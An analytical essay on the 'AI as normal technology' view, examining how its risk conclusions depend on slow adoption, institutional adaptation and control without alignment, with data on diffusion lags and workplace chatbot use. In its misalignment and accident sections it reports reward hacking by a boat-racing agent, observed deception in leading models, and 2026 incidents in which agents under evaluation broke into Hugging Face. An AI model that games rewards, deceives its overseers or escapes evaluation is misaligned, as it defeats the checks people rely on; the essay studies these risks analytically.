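# AI as normal technology: how much its risk conclusions depend on slow uptake and institutional adaptation

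## What the normal-technology view claims about speed

The normal-technology view holds that artificial intelligence (AI) is a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity, and that its effects come through slow social processes that people can steer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University on 15 April 2025. They wrote it to oppose the superintelligence view, which holds that AI may come to exceed human abilities so far that people lose control of it. The best-known recent statement of that view is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. According to *Lab vs. Life*, an outside comparison, the two views differ on where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative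 isolation, while Narayanan and Kapoor hold that progress comes from repeated exchange between research and real use.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "AI as normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool under human control, and consider it neither accurate nor useful to think of it as a humanlike intelligence. They predict that this will remain true for the foreseeable future, with transformative economic and social effects arriving over decades. They also argue that people should keep AI under control, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. The prediction is their median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. It extends to a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but they decline to say what comes after that.

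In September 2025, the two authors tried to clear up some confusion about the word "normal" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They use the word to mean that a long causal chain runs from a rise in AI capabilities to an effect on society, with many points where people can intervene. It does not mean minor or predictable, they wrote, and they cited AI companions as a social effect that surprised most observers. They also separated the economic half of their case from the safety half, since the arguments for them overlap little and a reader can accept one without the other.

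Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what its developer or user intends. For safety, Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on alignment than on control, by which they mean limits around a system, such as restricted access, monitoring, automatic stops and audits, that work whether or not the system is aligned. They also favour downstream defences, such as email filters or the screening of DNA orders, which sit where harm would occur and not inside the AI model. In policy they want resilience, meaning that society prepares to absorb shocks and limit damage instead of trying to prevent every shock. They reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

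### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their account of speed from the study of how innovations spread. They divide the path from laboratory to society into stages, and argue that something different slows each one. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, which have the same title as the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
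|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new AI method or model | Large language models | Hardware, cost, and crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Developers build a product or application with it | An AI code editor | Unreliability in real use, costly errors, unwritten knowledge |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use the product | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Learning, habits and workflows |
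| Diffusion, or uptake | Use spreads through society, and habits, organisations and laws change with it | Extreme personalisation | Reorganisation of firms, coordination, legal reform |

Deployment means making a system available for use, which a company can do in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that digital products can reach billions of devices at once, but argue that adoption means people actually using a product, not just having access to it.

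The last row of the table includes institutional adaptation, meaning the changes in laws, regulators, firms and professions that let a society use a technology safely. This is the least predictable part of the process, because reforming an institution takes collective action that may never happen, whereas individual users change their behaviour slowly but fairly steadily. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone involved can see the problems the delay causes.

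### Why the later stages take time

In high-stakes uses, safety is the main limit on how fast AI is adopted. Before the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had compiled a list of about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, including criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of these organisations still use decades-old statistics, mainly regression on a few hand-picked variables, and no application on the list uses transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the lag to the difficulty of testing, because the more complex and less intelligible a model is, the harder it is to anticipate every condition it will encounter. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that performed well in its developer's tests but badly in hospitals. Regulators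 such as the US Food and Drug Administration and laws such as the EU AI Act then enforce caution.

The list is better evidence that adoption lags than that safety concerns cause the lag. An agency may stay with regression because it is cheap and predicts well enough, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask for more empirical work on the reasons. In their account, regulation slows risky uses, but law also tends to fall behind technology, which scholars of regulation call the pacing problem. They concede that slow regulation is a problem even if diffusion never speeds up. Their more hopeful precedent is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators then introduced new curbs such as automatic trading halts.

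Outside high-stakes work, the speed of adoption depends on how quickly people change their habits. Someone who gets a new tool still has to rearrange the working day around it, find out where it helps and learn to avoid its mistakes. "AI as Normal Technology" therefore cautions against relying on headline counts of users. Many American adults had tried generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for only a small share of working hours.

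Much of what an organisation knows about its own work is tacit. Because nobody has written it down, developers cannot collect it from documents and train a model on it. They have to learn it by trying a product in one sector after another, and for complex tasks perhaps in one firm after another. Privacy rules, and firms' reluctance to share sensitive data with AI companies, limit how much developers can learn in many places at once.

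New knowledge about people is even slower to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that advances in medicine or economic policy will probably require interactions with people and organisations, or even experiments on them. Such experiments have downsides for society, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will not, and should not, let AI developers scale them up rapidly.

Applications improve through a loop between building and use. Developers discover what is wrong with a product when people use it, and people use it for more once developers have fixed it. The loop can run very fast where a computer can simulate the task. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, took only hours to learn to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades to go through a similar loop on real roads, where safety limited how far each round could expand on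 the last. Even low-risk products need a lot of work besides the model. Social media recommender systems run on increasingly general machine-learning models, but the surrounding business logic and interfaces can still take about a million lines of code.

Narayanan and Kapoor discount benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, because of the same gap between method and application. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam rewards recall of subject matter, at which language models excel, but leaves out much of what lawyers do, such as preparing a filing where reasonable colleagues would disagree about strategy. The work that would change the profession most if automated is also the hardest to score. They also argue that once a firm automates a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to work that machines do not yet do, so no large part of the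 economy becomes automated all at once.

More capable AI would weaken some of these reasons more than others. A better model would not remove rules on medical devices or limits on human experiments, but it could write the million lines of code. Tacit knowledge falls somewhere between, because an AI system that worked inside a firm for months could pick up some of it, as a new employee does, if the firm let it in. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI are external and should be. They are forecasting some of these limits and recommending others.

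### How American factories took up electricity

"AI as Normal Technology" cites a historical precedent from the economic historian Paul David, who in 1990 compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Economists at the time were puzzled that computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, and that the gains from electricity appeared in the statistics only in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first central power stations.

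*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives the clearest account of what happened inside the factories, drawing on reports by engineers and owners at the time. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The whole network turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the entire plant.

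Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. During the same decade, some manufacturers switched to group drive, in which a motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning a total of about a mile of shafting. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the direct saving was small.

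The large gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Owners could place machines in the sequence of the work, run cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, but they show that some engineers understood the benefit two decades before it appeared in national figures, so a lack of knowledge among leading engineers does not explain the delay.

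Electric motors provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace the delay largely to old plants that still worked and were unprofitable to scrap. Many firms added motors to their existing equipment, and fully electric plants, often single-storey, spread when investment boomed in the 1920s. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online walkthrough of David's 1990 paper, adds that architects and electrical engineers had to learn the new designs site by site, and that the best electric factories appeared first in fast-growing industries such as tobacco and transport equipment. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, workers also gained autonomy, and firms had to hire and train differently.

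David and Wright report that total factor productivity in manufacturing, meaning output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades. It then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

Factory redesign explains only part of that acceleration and only part of the delay before it. Electricity became much cheaper for industrial customers only after 1914–17. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which pushed firms to use labour better. The walkthrough of David's paper attributes about half of the acceleration to electric motors. The 40 years are therefore a poor measure of how long organisations need to adapt to a new tool, because they include waiting for cheap power, for old buildings to wear out and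 for a change in the labour market that had little to do with electricity.

### Have the lags become shorter?

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention. They adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

The most recent estimates come from the World Intellectual Property Organization, where Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies and 139 countries. In their work an adoption lag is the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. They report that lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. The averages for single technologies vary widely:

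| Technology | Year of invention in the data | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The decline in lags is real, but the newest figures, such as the two-year lag for 4G, reflect deployment more than adoption. All the technologies in the sample from after 1990 are generations of mobile network, and the data count the people a network covers, whether or not they use it. Solar panels and electric vehicles, which need new physical equipment, took decades. Fink and colleagues also found that developing economies now receive technologies sooner than they once did, but on average use them at about 53% of the intensity of advanced economies.

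Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that diffusion no longer fits the textbook S-curve once the data include intensity of use. The S-curve starts slowly, steepens and levels off as the last users join, but people can keep increasing their use of a technology long after the number of users has levelled off.

*After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares the uptake of AI with that of earlier consumer goods. In its fitted trends, the time for a technology to reach 70% of US households falls from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. Extended to 2022, these trends suggest about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 10.5 years to reach 30%. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, had 10% of the US population as weekly users in just under two years and 30% about six months after that. The sample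 is mostly successful household electronics, and the comparison is between individuals and households, but neither flaw is large enough to explain the gap.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that comparisons of this kind make AI adoption look faster than it is, because they count people who have tried it, and a chatbot costs little or nothing to try while a personal computer was expensive. They wrote that it was not even clear whether diffusion is quicker today than in the past. The evidence is against them on how quickly technologies arrive and are first used, but none of these datasets directly measures the reorganisation of work, which is the part their argument needs most.

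### Where the comparison with software is weak

A factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electricity needed new motors, new wiring and often a new building. A firm that wants to use a language model usually already has the computers and internet connection. The largest single cause of delay in electrifying factories was that existing buildings and machinery still worked and were too valuable to scrap. Firms adopting language models face no close equivalent.

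The difference is even greater for upgrades. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's AI models through the company's programming interface moves to the newest model within two months. Building AI into a firm's processes for the first time may take years, but a better model can then replace the old one almost at once, so firms that already use AI could benefit quickly from gains in capability. AI can also write software and help plan a firm's reorganisation, whereas the dynamo could not help owners redesign their factories.

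Other differences suggest slower uptake. David warned against reading the parallel too literally, partly because, as *The Dynamo & the Computer* summarises his argument, a firm's data and procedures do not wear out as machinery does. Owners eventually had to replace old steam plants, but an old approval process or filing system can last indefinitely. New firms avoid this problem. Electric factories appeared first in growing industries, which suggests that early gains from AI may appear there too, but start-ups seldom replace hospitals, courts or ministries.

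### What happens if methods improve much faster

Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", though they doubt that methods will advance rapidly. Researchers have often crowded around popular ideas, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades, and hardware and cost still constrain new approaches. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces better AI systems, might bring unbounded speedups, but they expect the automation of research to grow gradually.

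The normal-technology view's claim about speed rests on the premise that AI's benefits and risks both arise mainly from deployment, not development. A better model in a laboratory therefore changes little until someone builds it into a product and others learn to use it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* applies this reasoning to news about AI. Some readers had moved towards the view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025. The guide calls this strange, because the view had never included a prediction that capabilities would stop improving, and adds that a breakthrough should not count against the view either.

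The conclusion therefore depends on the premise that AI's effects come through wide adoption. This premise is well founded for effects on the whole economy, because national productivity cannot rise much until many firms change how they work. It is less secure where a few users are enough to produce the effect, since a company can deploy a model to its own staff, or a single attacker can use one, without wide adoption. Slow average uptake also gives little protection against a capability jump, a large rise in what AI can do that happens too quickly for institutions to respond, if the first people to use the new ability can do serious harm with it.

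Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that safety regulation might be harder if adoption were so rapid that regulators could not intervene in time. In April 2025 they knew of no such case in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation, and they named the adoption rate of new applications as a key measure to watch.

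## The risk conclusions and the premise each rests on

In the later parts of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the normal-technology view to accidents, races between competitors to cut corners on safety, misuse, catastrophic misalignment and systemic harms such as inequality, and then to policy. Their reasoning combines five premises:

- Harm arises when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it.
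- Organisations take up AI slowly in high-stakes work.
- Laws, regulators, firms and professions adapt during that time.
- People can control AI systems without aligning them.
- AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI.

Each conclusion uses a different mix. A premise is load-bearing for a conclusion if the conclusion no longer follows without it.

### Accidents

Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial pressure to prevent many accidents, since a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using. They put the main responsibility on developers and the organisations that deploy AI. Safety regulation then covers cases where carelessness does not cost a company enough to deter it.

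Companies also need practical ways to prevent accidents, so this part of the argument depends on being able to control AI systems. Many of the methods come from older branches of engineering and computing. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a harmless state, and the principle of least privilege gives a program access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor see little use in having a person approve every decision, because either the person soon approves everything without looking or the product loses the market to a less safe one. They prefer audits, and monitoring that brings in a person when something unusual happens. They also include using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones.

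Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of losing control as a chain in which AI becomes more capable, its capabilities bring it power, and people can then no longer control it. People who hold the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they rely on alignment to make such systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably rise indefinitely, and focus on limiting the power AI systems gain.

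"AI as Normal Technology" argues that controlling AI is much easier if AI never becomes meaningfully more capable than people using AI. It argues that this won't happen because people owe most of their abilities to tools and knowledge rather than biology, so better AI also makes people more able. Chess is an exception, since a human partner can add almost nothing to a modern program's play, but the paper argues that few real tasks depend so heavily on speed. Nuclear reactors do need very fast reactions, and engineers give that part of the work to narrow automated tools while people keep control of the whole reactor.

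The reactor example is less reassuring for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Perhaps no single step needs superhuman speed, but a firm that runs thousands of agents cannot have people read everything they do. Other AI systems must do most of the monitoring, and people are in control only to the extent that those systems are reliable. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the premise altogether. It predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting models will make arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant.

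Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that market incentives have limits. If one company's agent ran almost every consumer device, a failure could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and the company later going out of business would do little to make up for the loss. They propose preventing such concentration.

The conclusion about accidents depends partly on slow uptake, which gives regulators time to notice where the market fails. It depends more on whether companies use the control methods they have, and Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their minds about this. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they concede they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They wrote it after agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and they think known control methods would have prevented the break-in.

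### Races to cut corners

A race to cut corners begins when competitors deploy increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight, and careful companies lose business to careless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about such races more in the deployment of applications than in the development of models. They consider the problem an old one and cite American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants, garment factories and early aviation. Customers and workers could not easily judge the safety of a product or workplace, so companies saved money on safety and other people suffered the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulation ends such a race by making companies bear the financial consequences of poor safety, through inspections, legal liability or labelling.

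"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI races will differ between sectors and recommends separate rules for each. Its encouraging example is driverless cars, where the more careful companies have mostly done better. Its more worrying example is social media, where TikTok pressured its competitors to fill their feeds with more algorithmic recommendations. Regulators were slow to act, partly because researchers still dispute what harm a feed does, whereas investigators can usually trace a crash to a vehicle. Transport has also had over a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the car few people considered safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

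These examples support the claim that regulation can end a race, but also show how long it can take. In mining, the problem lasted from the nineteenth century into the twentieth, and society could tolerate the delay because each accident was limited in size. Late regulation is good enough for AI only if careless deployment spreads slowly or does limited harm in the meantime, so the argument depends on slow uptake.

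Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason to expect a race between countries, because a country with lax rules mostly suffers the accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons. States raced to build weapons but not power stations, and local safety fears produced a backlash that held the nuclear power industry back. They admit that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win, though they saw no sign of this in April 2025. The comparison with nuclear power fits an AI system in a hospital better than an agent with internet access, which can cause damage in another country as easily as at home.

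"AI as Normal Technology" excludes military AI from its argument because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. This is a large omission from a conclusion about races to deploy AI, since armed forces have an obvious reason to deploy a risky system before a rival does. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan listed military AI among the risks that need investment in defences.

### Misuse

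Developers usually try to prevent misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this protection brittle and expect it to remain so, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context that the model lacks. In a phishing attack, for example, an attacker might use AI to scan social media profiles, choose targets at a company and write a persuasive email to each one. None of these tasks is malicious on its own. The attacker's own software combines them into an attack, and the model that writes the email cannot tell phishing from marketing. A developer could give the model much more information about each user, but this would violate the principle of least privilege and expose personal data to theft.

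Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on downstream defences against misuse. For phishing, these include email filters, browser warnings about malicious websites, operating system security features and staff training. Such defences have improved over decades against human attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor think companies can strengthen them against attackers who use AI. For biological weapons, they favour checks when someone tries to obtain the materials. They still see some value in training models to refuse harmful requests, since it deters casual offenders.

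The same capabilities can help defenders. Google has added language models to its tools for fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs, and has found security flaws that earlier methods missed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers made models useless for this work, defenders would lose a tool, while determined attackers would train their own models.

Slow uptake barely supports the conclusion about misuse and can even weaken it. A criminal can use a new model without passing a safety review or reorganising a workforce, while a hospital that takes years to replace old software stays exposed for years. The conclusion depends on defenders adapting quickly, and on a premise beyond the original five, that AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that automated searches for software flaws tended to favour defence.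 By September 2026, they considered it plausible that more capable agents would upset that balance, and called for urgent action.

### Catastrophic misalignment

Misalignment differs from misuse because nobody intends harm, and from accidents because nothing has malfunctioned. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside everyday cases, such as a chatbot's offensive answers, and ask whether misalignment in advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They call this by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

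Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when the true risk may be zero and further research or observation could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and the 2% reflected the astronomers' limited knowledge of its path. Further measurements settled the question. A 10% estimate of the risk of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because the outcome depends largely on events that have not happened yet, and more observation will probably not settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, like the asteroid.

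A risk that is speculative in this sense can still be substantial. Before the extra measurements, a 2% chance of impact was a good reason to keep watching YR4. The comparison also has a weakness, because the risk of misalignment, unlike an asteroid's path, depends partly on how companies decide to design and train their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some designs are riskier than others, and they single out reinforcement learning, or training by reward, when it pursues one simple objective over a long period. An agent trained this way to play a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the course. If future design choices affect the risk, part of the uncertainty is like the uncertainty about nuclear war, and no measurement made today can remove it.

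Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case that misalignment will not lead to catastrophe with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible. Because power would help it do so, the system takes over the world's resources and leaves none for people. They argue that nobody would have trusted such a system with important decisions. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them or break traffic laws, and its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. In their view, organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably, so a system that takes commands too literally fails early.

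A good record in minor tasks does more to answer the worry about literal-minded systems than the worry about deceptive alignment. It proves very little about a deceptive system, which would behave well during testing and early use but harmfully once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They treat it as an important engineering problem that developers can address during development and after deployment. Advances in AI should also improve the detection of deception, and developers have the advantage of being able to examine the inside of the model. Financial controls, safety regulation and the defences against misuse would provide further layers of protection. The conclusion about deception therefore depends less on slow uptake than on control and the premise that people using AI can keep up with AI.

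### Systemic harms

Narayanan and Kapoor also list harms that fall short of catastrophe but affect whole societies, including entrenched discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. People and organisations cause these harms by using AI to pursue their own interests, which makes existing problems worse. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought rapid urbanisation, harsh working conditions and exploitation.

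They write that these risks become "far more important" than the catastrophic ones if AI is normal technology. This ranking depends on the arguments that catastrophic risk is low, including the argument for control without alignment, but the seriousness of the harms doesn't depend on those arguments. Job losses would do more harm if uptake were fast, because workers and welfare systems would have less time to adjust.

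The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell in June 2026, agrees with much of it but finds their remedies too mild. He thinks they use resilience as a catch-all and pay too little attention to how AI strengthens companies and investors who already have too much power. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose concentrated power, and this is one of their main reasons for rejecting nonproliferation. But supporting competition among AI companies is a weaker response than Ohm wants, and a society that recovers well from shocks can still become steadily more unequal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they should have been clearer about the role of resilience in dealing with diffuse risks as well as catastrophes.

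### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a median outcome without probabilities because they think estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from a long record of similar ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI risk have neither a comparable record nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. But a median leaves out the unlikely outcomes that worry people most, so someone could agree that AI will most probably remain under control and still want protection in case it does not.

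"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience because it recommends policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. The shocks it considers include a sudden rise in attackers' capabilities and the theft or public release of a powerful model. The case for resilience therefore does not depend on capabilities arriving gradually, although the preparation has to come before the harm.

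Many of the measures that "AI as Normal Technology" proposes would help whatever AI becomes, such as early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government, compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Others would help if AI is normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. These include releasing open models, giving wide access to AI for defence, and having several regulators instead of one. The paper recommends them cautiously, with readiness to change course. A government could do that with its regulators but not with open models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

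Nonproliferation would instead rely on measures such as export controls, licences for building models or a ban on open ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce such limits. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, the cost of building them is insignificant for states and falling for everyone else, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. Enforcing the limits would require unprecedented international coordination and increasingly harsh measures.

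"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that nonproliferation would make society more fragile. If many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the model leaked, society would have no other defences. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the access they need to study the most powerful systems.

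The objection about enforcement does not require slow uptake, and it is strongest if powerful AI becomes cheap quickly. It is weaker against a temporary delay than against a lasting ban, since a few months of restricted access could let defenders repair their systems before attackers obtain a new model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence today and want it to become central. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, and they say that institutions need serious reform. Resilience therefore depends heavily on institutional adaptation, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the least predictable part of diffusion.

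### Where slow uptake enters the safety case

Narayanan and Kapoor do not sort their conclusions by premise, and some entries below are open to dispute. Misalignment has two rows because calling the risk speculative is a weaker claim than expecting ordinary testing and control to prevent it.

| Conclusion | Harm arises at deployment | High-stakes uptake is slow | Institutions adapt in time | Control works without alignment | AI is no more capable than people using it |
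|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets and safety rules can manage accidents | Load-bearing | Helps | Load-bearing where markets fail | Load-bearing | Load-bearing |
| Sector rules can stop races to cut corners | Load-bearing | Load-bearing | Load-bearing | Helps | Not needed |
| Downstream defences are the best answer to misuse | Load-bearing | Not needed | Load-bearing | Not needed | Helps |
| Catastrophic misalignment is speculative | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
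| Testing and control will prevent catastrophic misalignment | Load-bearing | Load-bearing | Helps | Load-bearing | Load-bearing |
| Systemic harms matter more than catastrophic ones | Helps | Helps | Helps | Load-bearing | Load-bearing |
| Resilience is better than nonproliferation | Helps | Not needed | Load-bearing | Helps | Load-bearing |

Slow uptake matters to the conclusion about arms races because regulators need time to respond, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption rate of new AI applications a "key metric". They do not say what rate would be too fast. The limit presumably varies by sector, since a regulator that can suspend a licence within days can cope with faster adoption than one that needs a new law.

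The conclusion about misalignment depends mainly on the order in which organisations hand over tasks. A firm could move a system from minor to major work quite quickly and still be safe if any serious fault appeared during the minor work. Slow uptake makes it more likely that a fault will appear then, because the firm sees the system in more situations before the stakes rise. The protection disappears if competition leads the firm to skip stages, or if a fault appears only when the system has more power.

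Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents of 2026 support their expectation of early warnings, because the "rogue" agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and failures during testing should affect nobody outside the company. It is also uncertain how long a warning period would last. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by both groups of authors, records that the AI 2027 authors also expect continuous progress, but with a rapid acceleration around the time AI automates AI research. Institutions could then have very little time between a warning and a disaster, even if progress is continuous.

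### Can the safety case stand on its own?

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they separate the economic and safety halves of their view because the two rest on different claims. The economic half rests on the claim that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety half rests mainly on the claim that people can control AI without aligning it, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote did not seem particularly hard. Both halves assume that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it.

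The separation is most convincing for accidents. A firm can restrict what an AI agent may access however many other firms use similar agents. Someone who doubts that control will work can also still expect the productivity gains to take decades. The separation is incomplete for races and misalignment, because the safety argument there depends on slow uptake in important work.

The economic and safety cases also share the premise that AI's effects arise at deployment. This premise is weaker for harms than for benefits, because a model can attack another company's computers while it is still being evaluated. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that they paid too little attention to safety risks during development and evaluation. This correction weakens the safety case but barely affects the economic case, which is some evidence that the two are distinct.

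But both could fail together if the shared assumption about superintelligence is wrong. The guide warns that if its authors are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) similarly defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement.

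Speed also affects control in a way the guide did not discuss. Kapoor and Narayanan no longer describe controlling AI agents as easy. They call it "not a solved problem", but are cautiously optimistic that it can keep pace with AI capabilities if companies and governments invest enough. They want research into better methods, usable tools based on existing methods, and organisational changes to ensure that companies adopt the tools. Safety methods therefore go through much the same stages as any other technology, from invention to adoption, so the organisational habits that delay AI's economic effects can also delay its safeguards.

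## Chatbots at work, 2022 to 2026

Generative AI means systems, such as ChatGPT, that produce text, images or other content in response to a prompt. Its use in ordinary jobs is the best-measured case of AI uptake, because American statisticians, economists and pollsters have asked workers and firms about it repeatedly since 2023. Their headline results run from under a fifth to nearly nine in ten, mostly because they count different things:

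- Access means that a worker could use an AI tool, because an employer or a website offers it.
- Any use means that a person or firm used one at least once in some period.
- Hours of use means the share of working time that AI assists.
- Changed ways of working means that a firm has rearranged tasks, staff or responsibilities around the tool.

Deployment can give people access to AI in a day, but diffusion also requires firms to reorganize, which is slower. People who think uptake is fast usually cite numbers of users, paying customers and company revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor instead look at how long people use AI and for what. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that "deployment is not diffusion" and that the number of people with access reveals little without that information.

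### The essay's sum, redone for 2026

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes its main figures on generative AI use from an August 2024 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The essay's estimate of a 0.125% to 0.875% productivity gain follows if AI saves a quarter of the time on the work it assists and workers fill the saved time with other useful work.

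The survey team now questions about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 online every quarter and weights the answers to match official employment data. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026, 62% of adults used generative AI for some purpose and 45% of workers used it for their jobs. The paper treats these as minimum figures because people may not notice AI built into other software. The quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) starts at 33% in August 2024, dips to 31% that November and has risen every quarter since.

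Workers also use AI for a larger share of their hours than before. The figures in the two right-hand columns below come from *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog.

| | August 2024, as in the essay | Late 2024, new time categories | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours that AI assisted | 0.5–3.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Time saved per assisted hour | about 25% | about 39% | about 35% |
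| Time saved as a share of all work hours | 0.125–0.875% | 1.6% | 2.2% |

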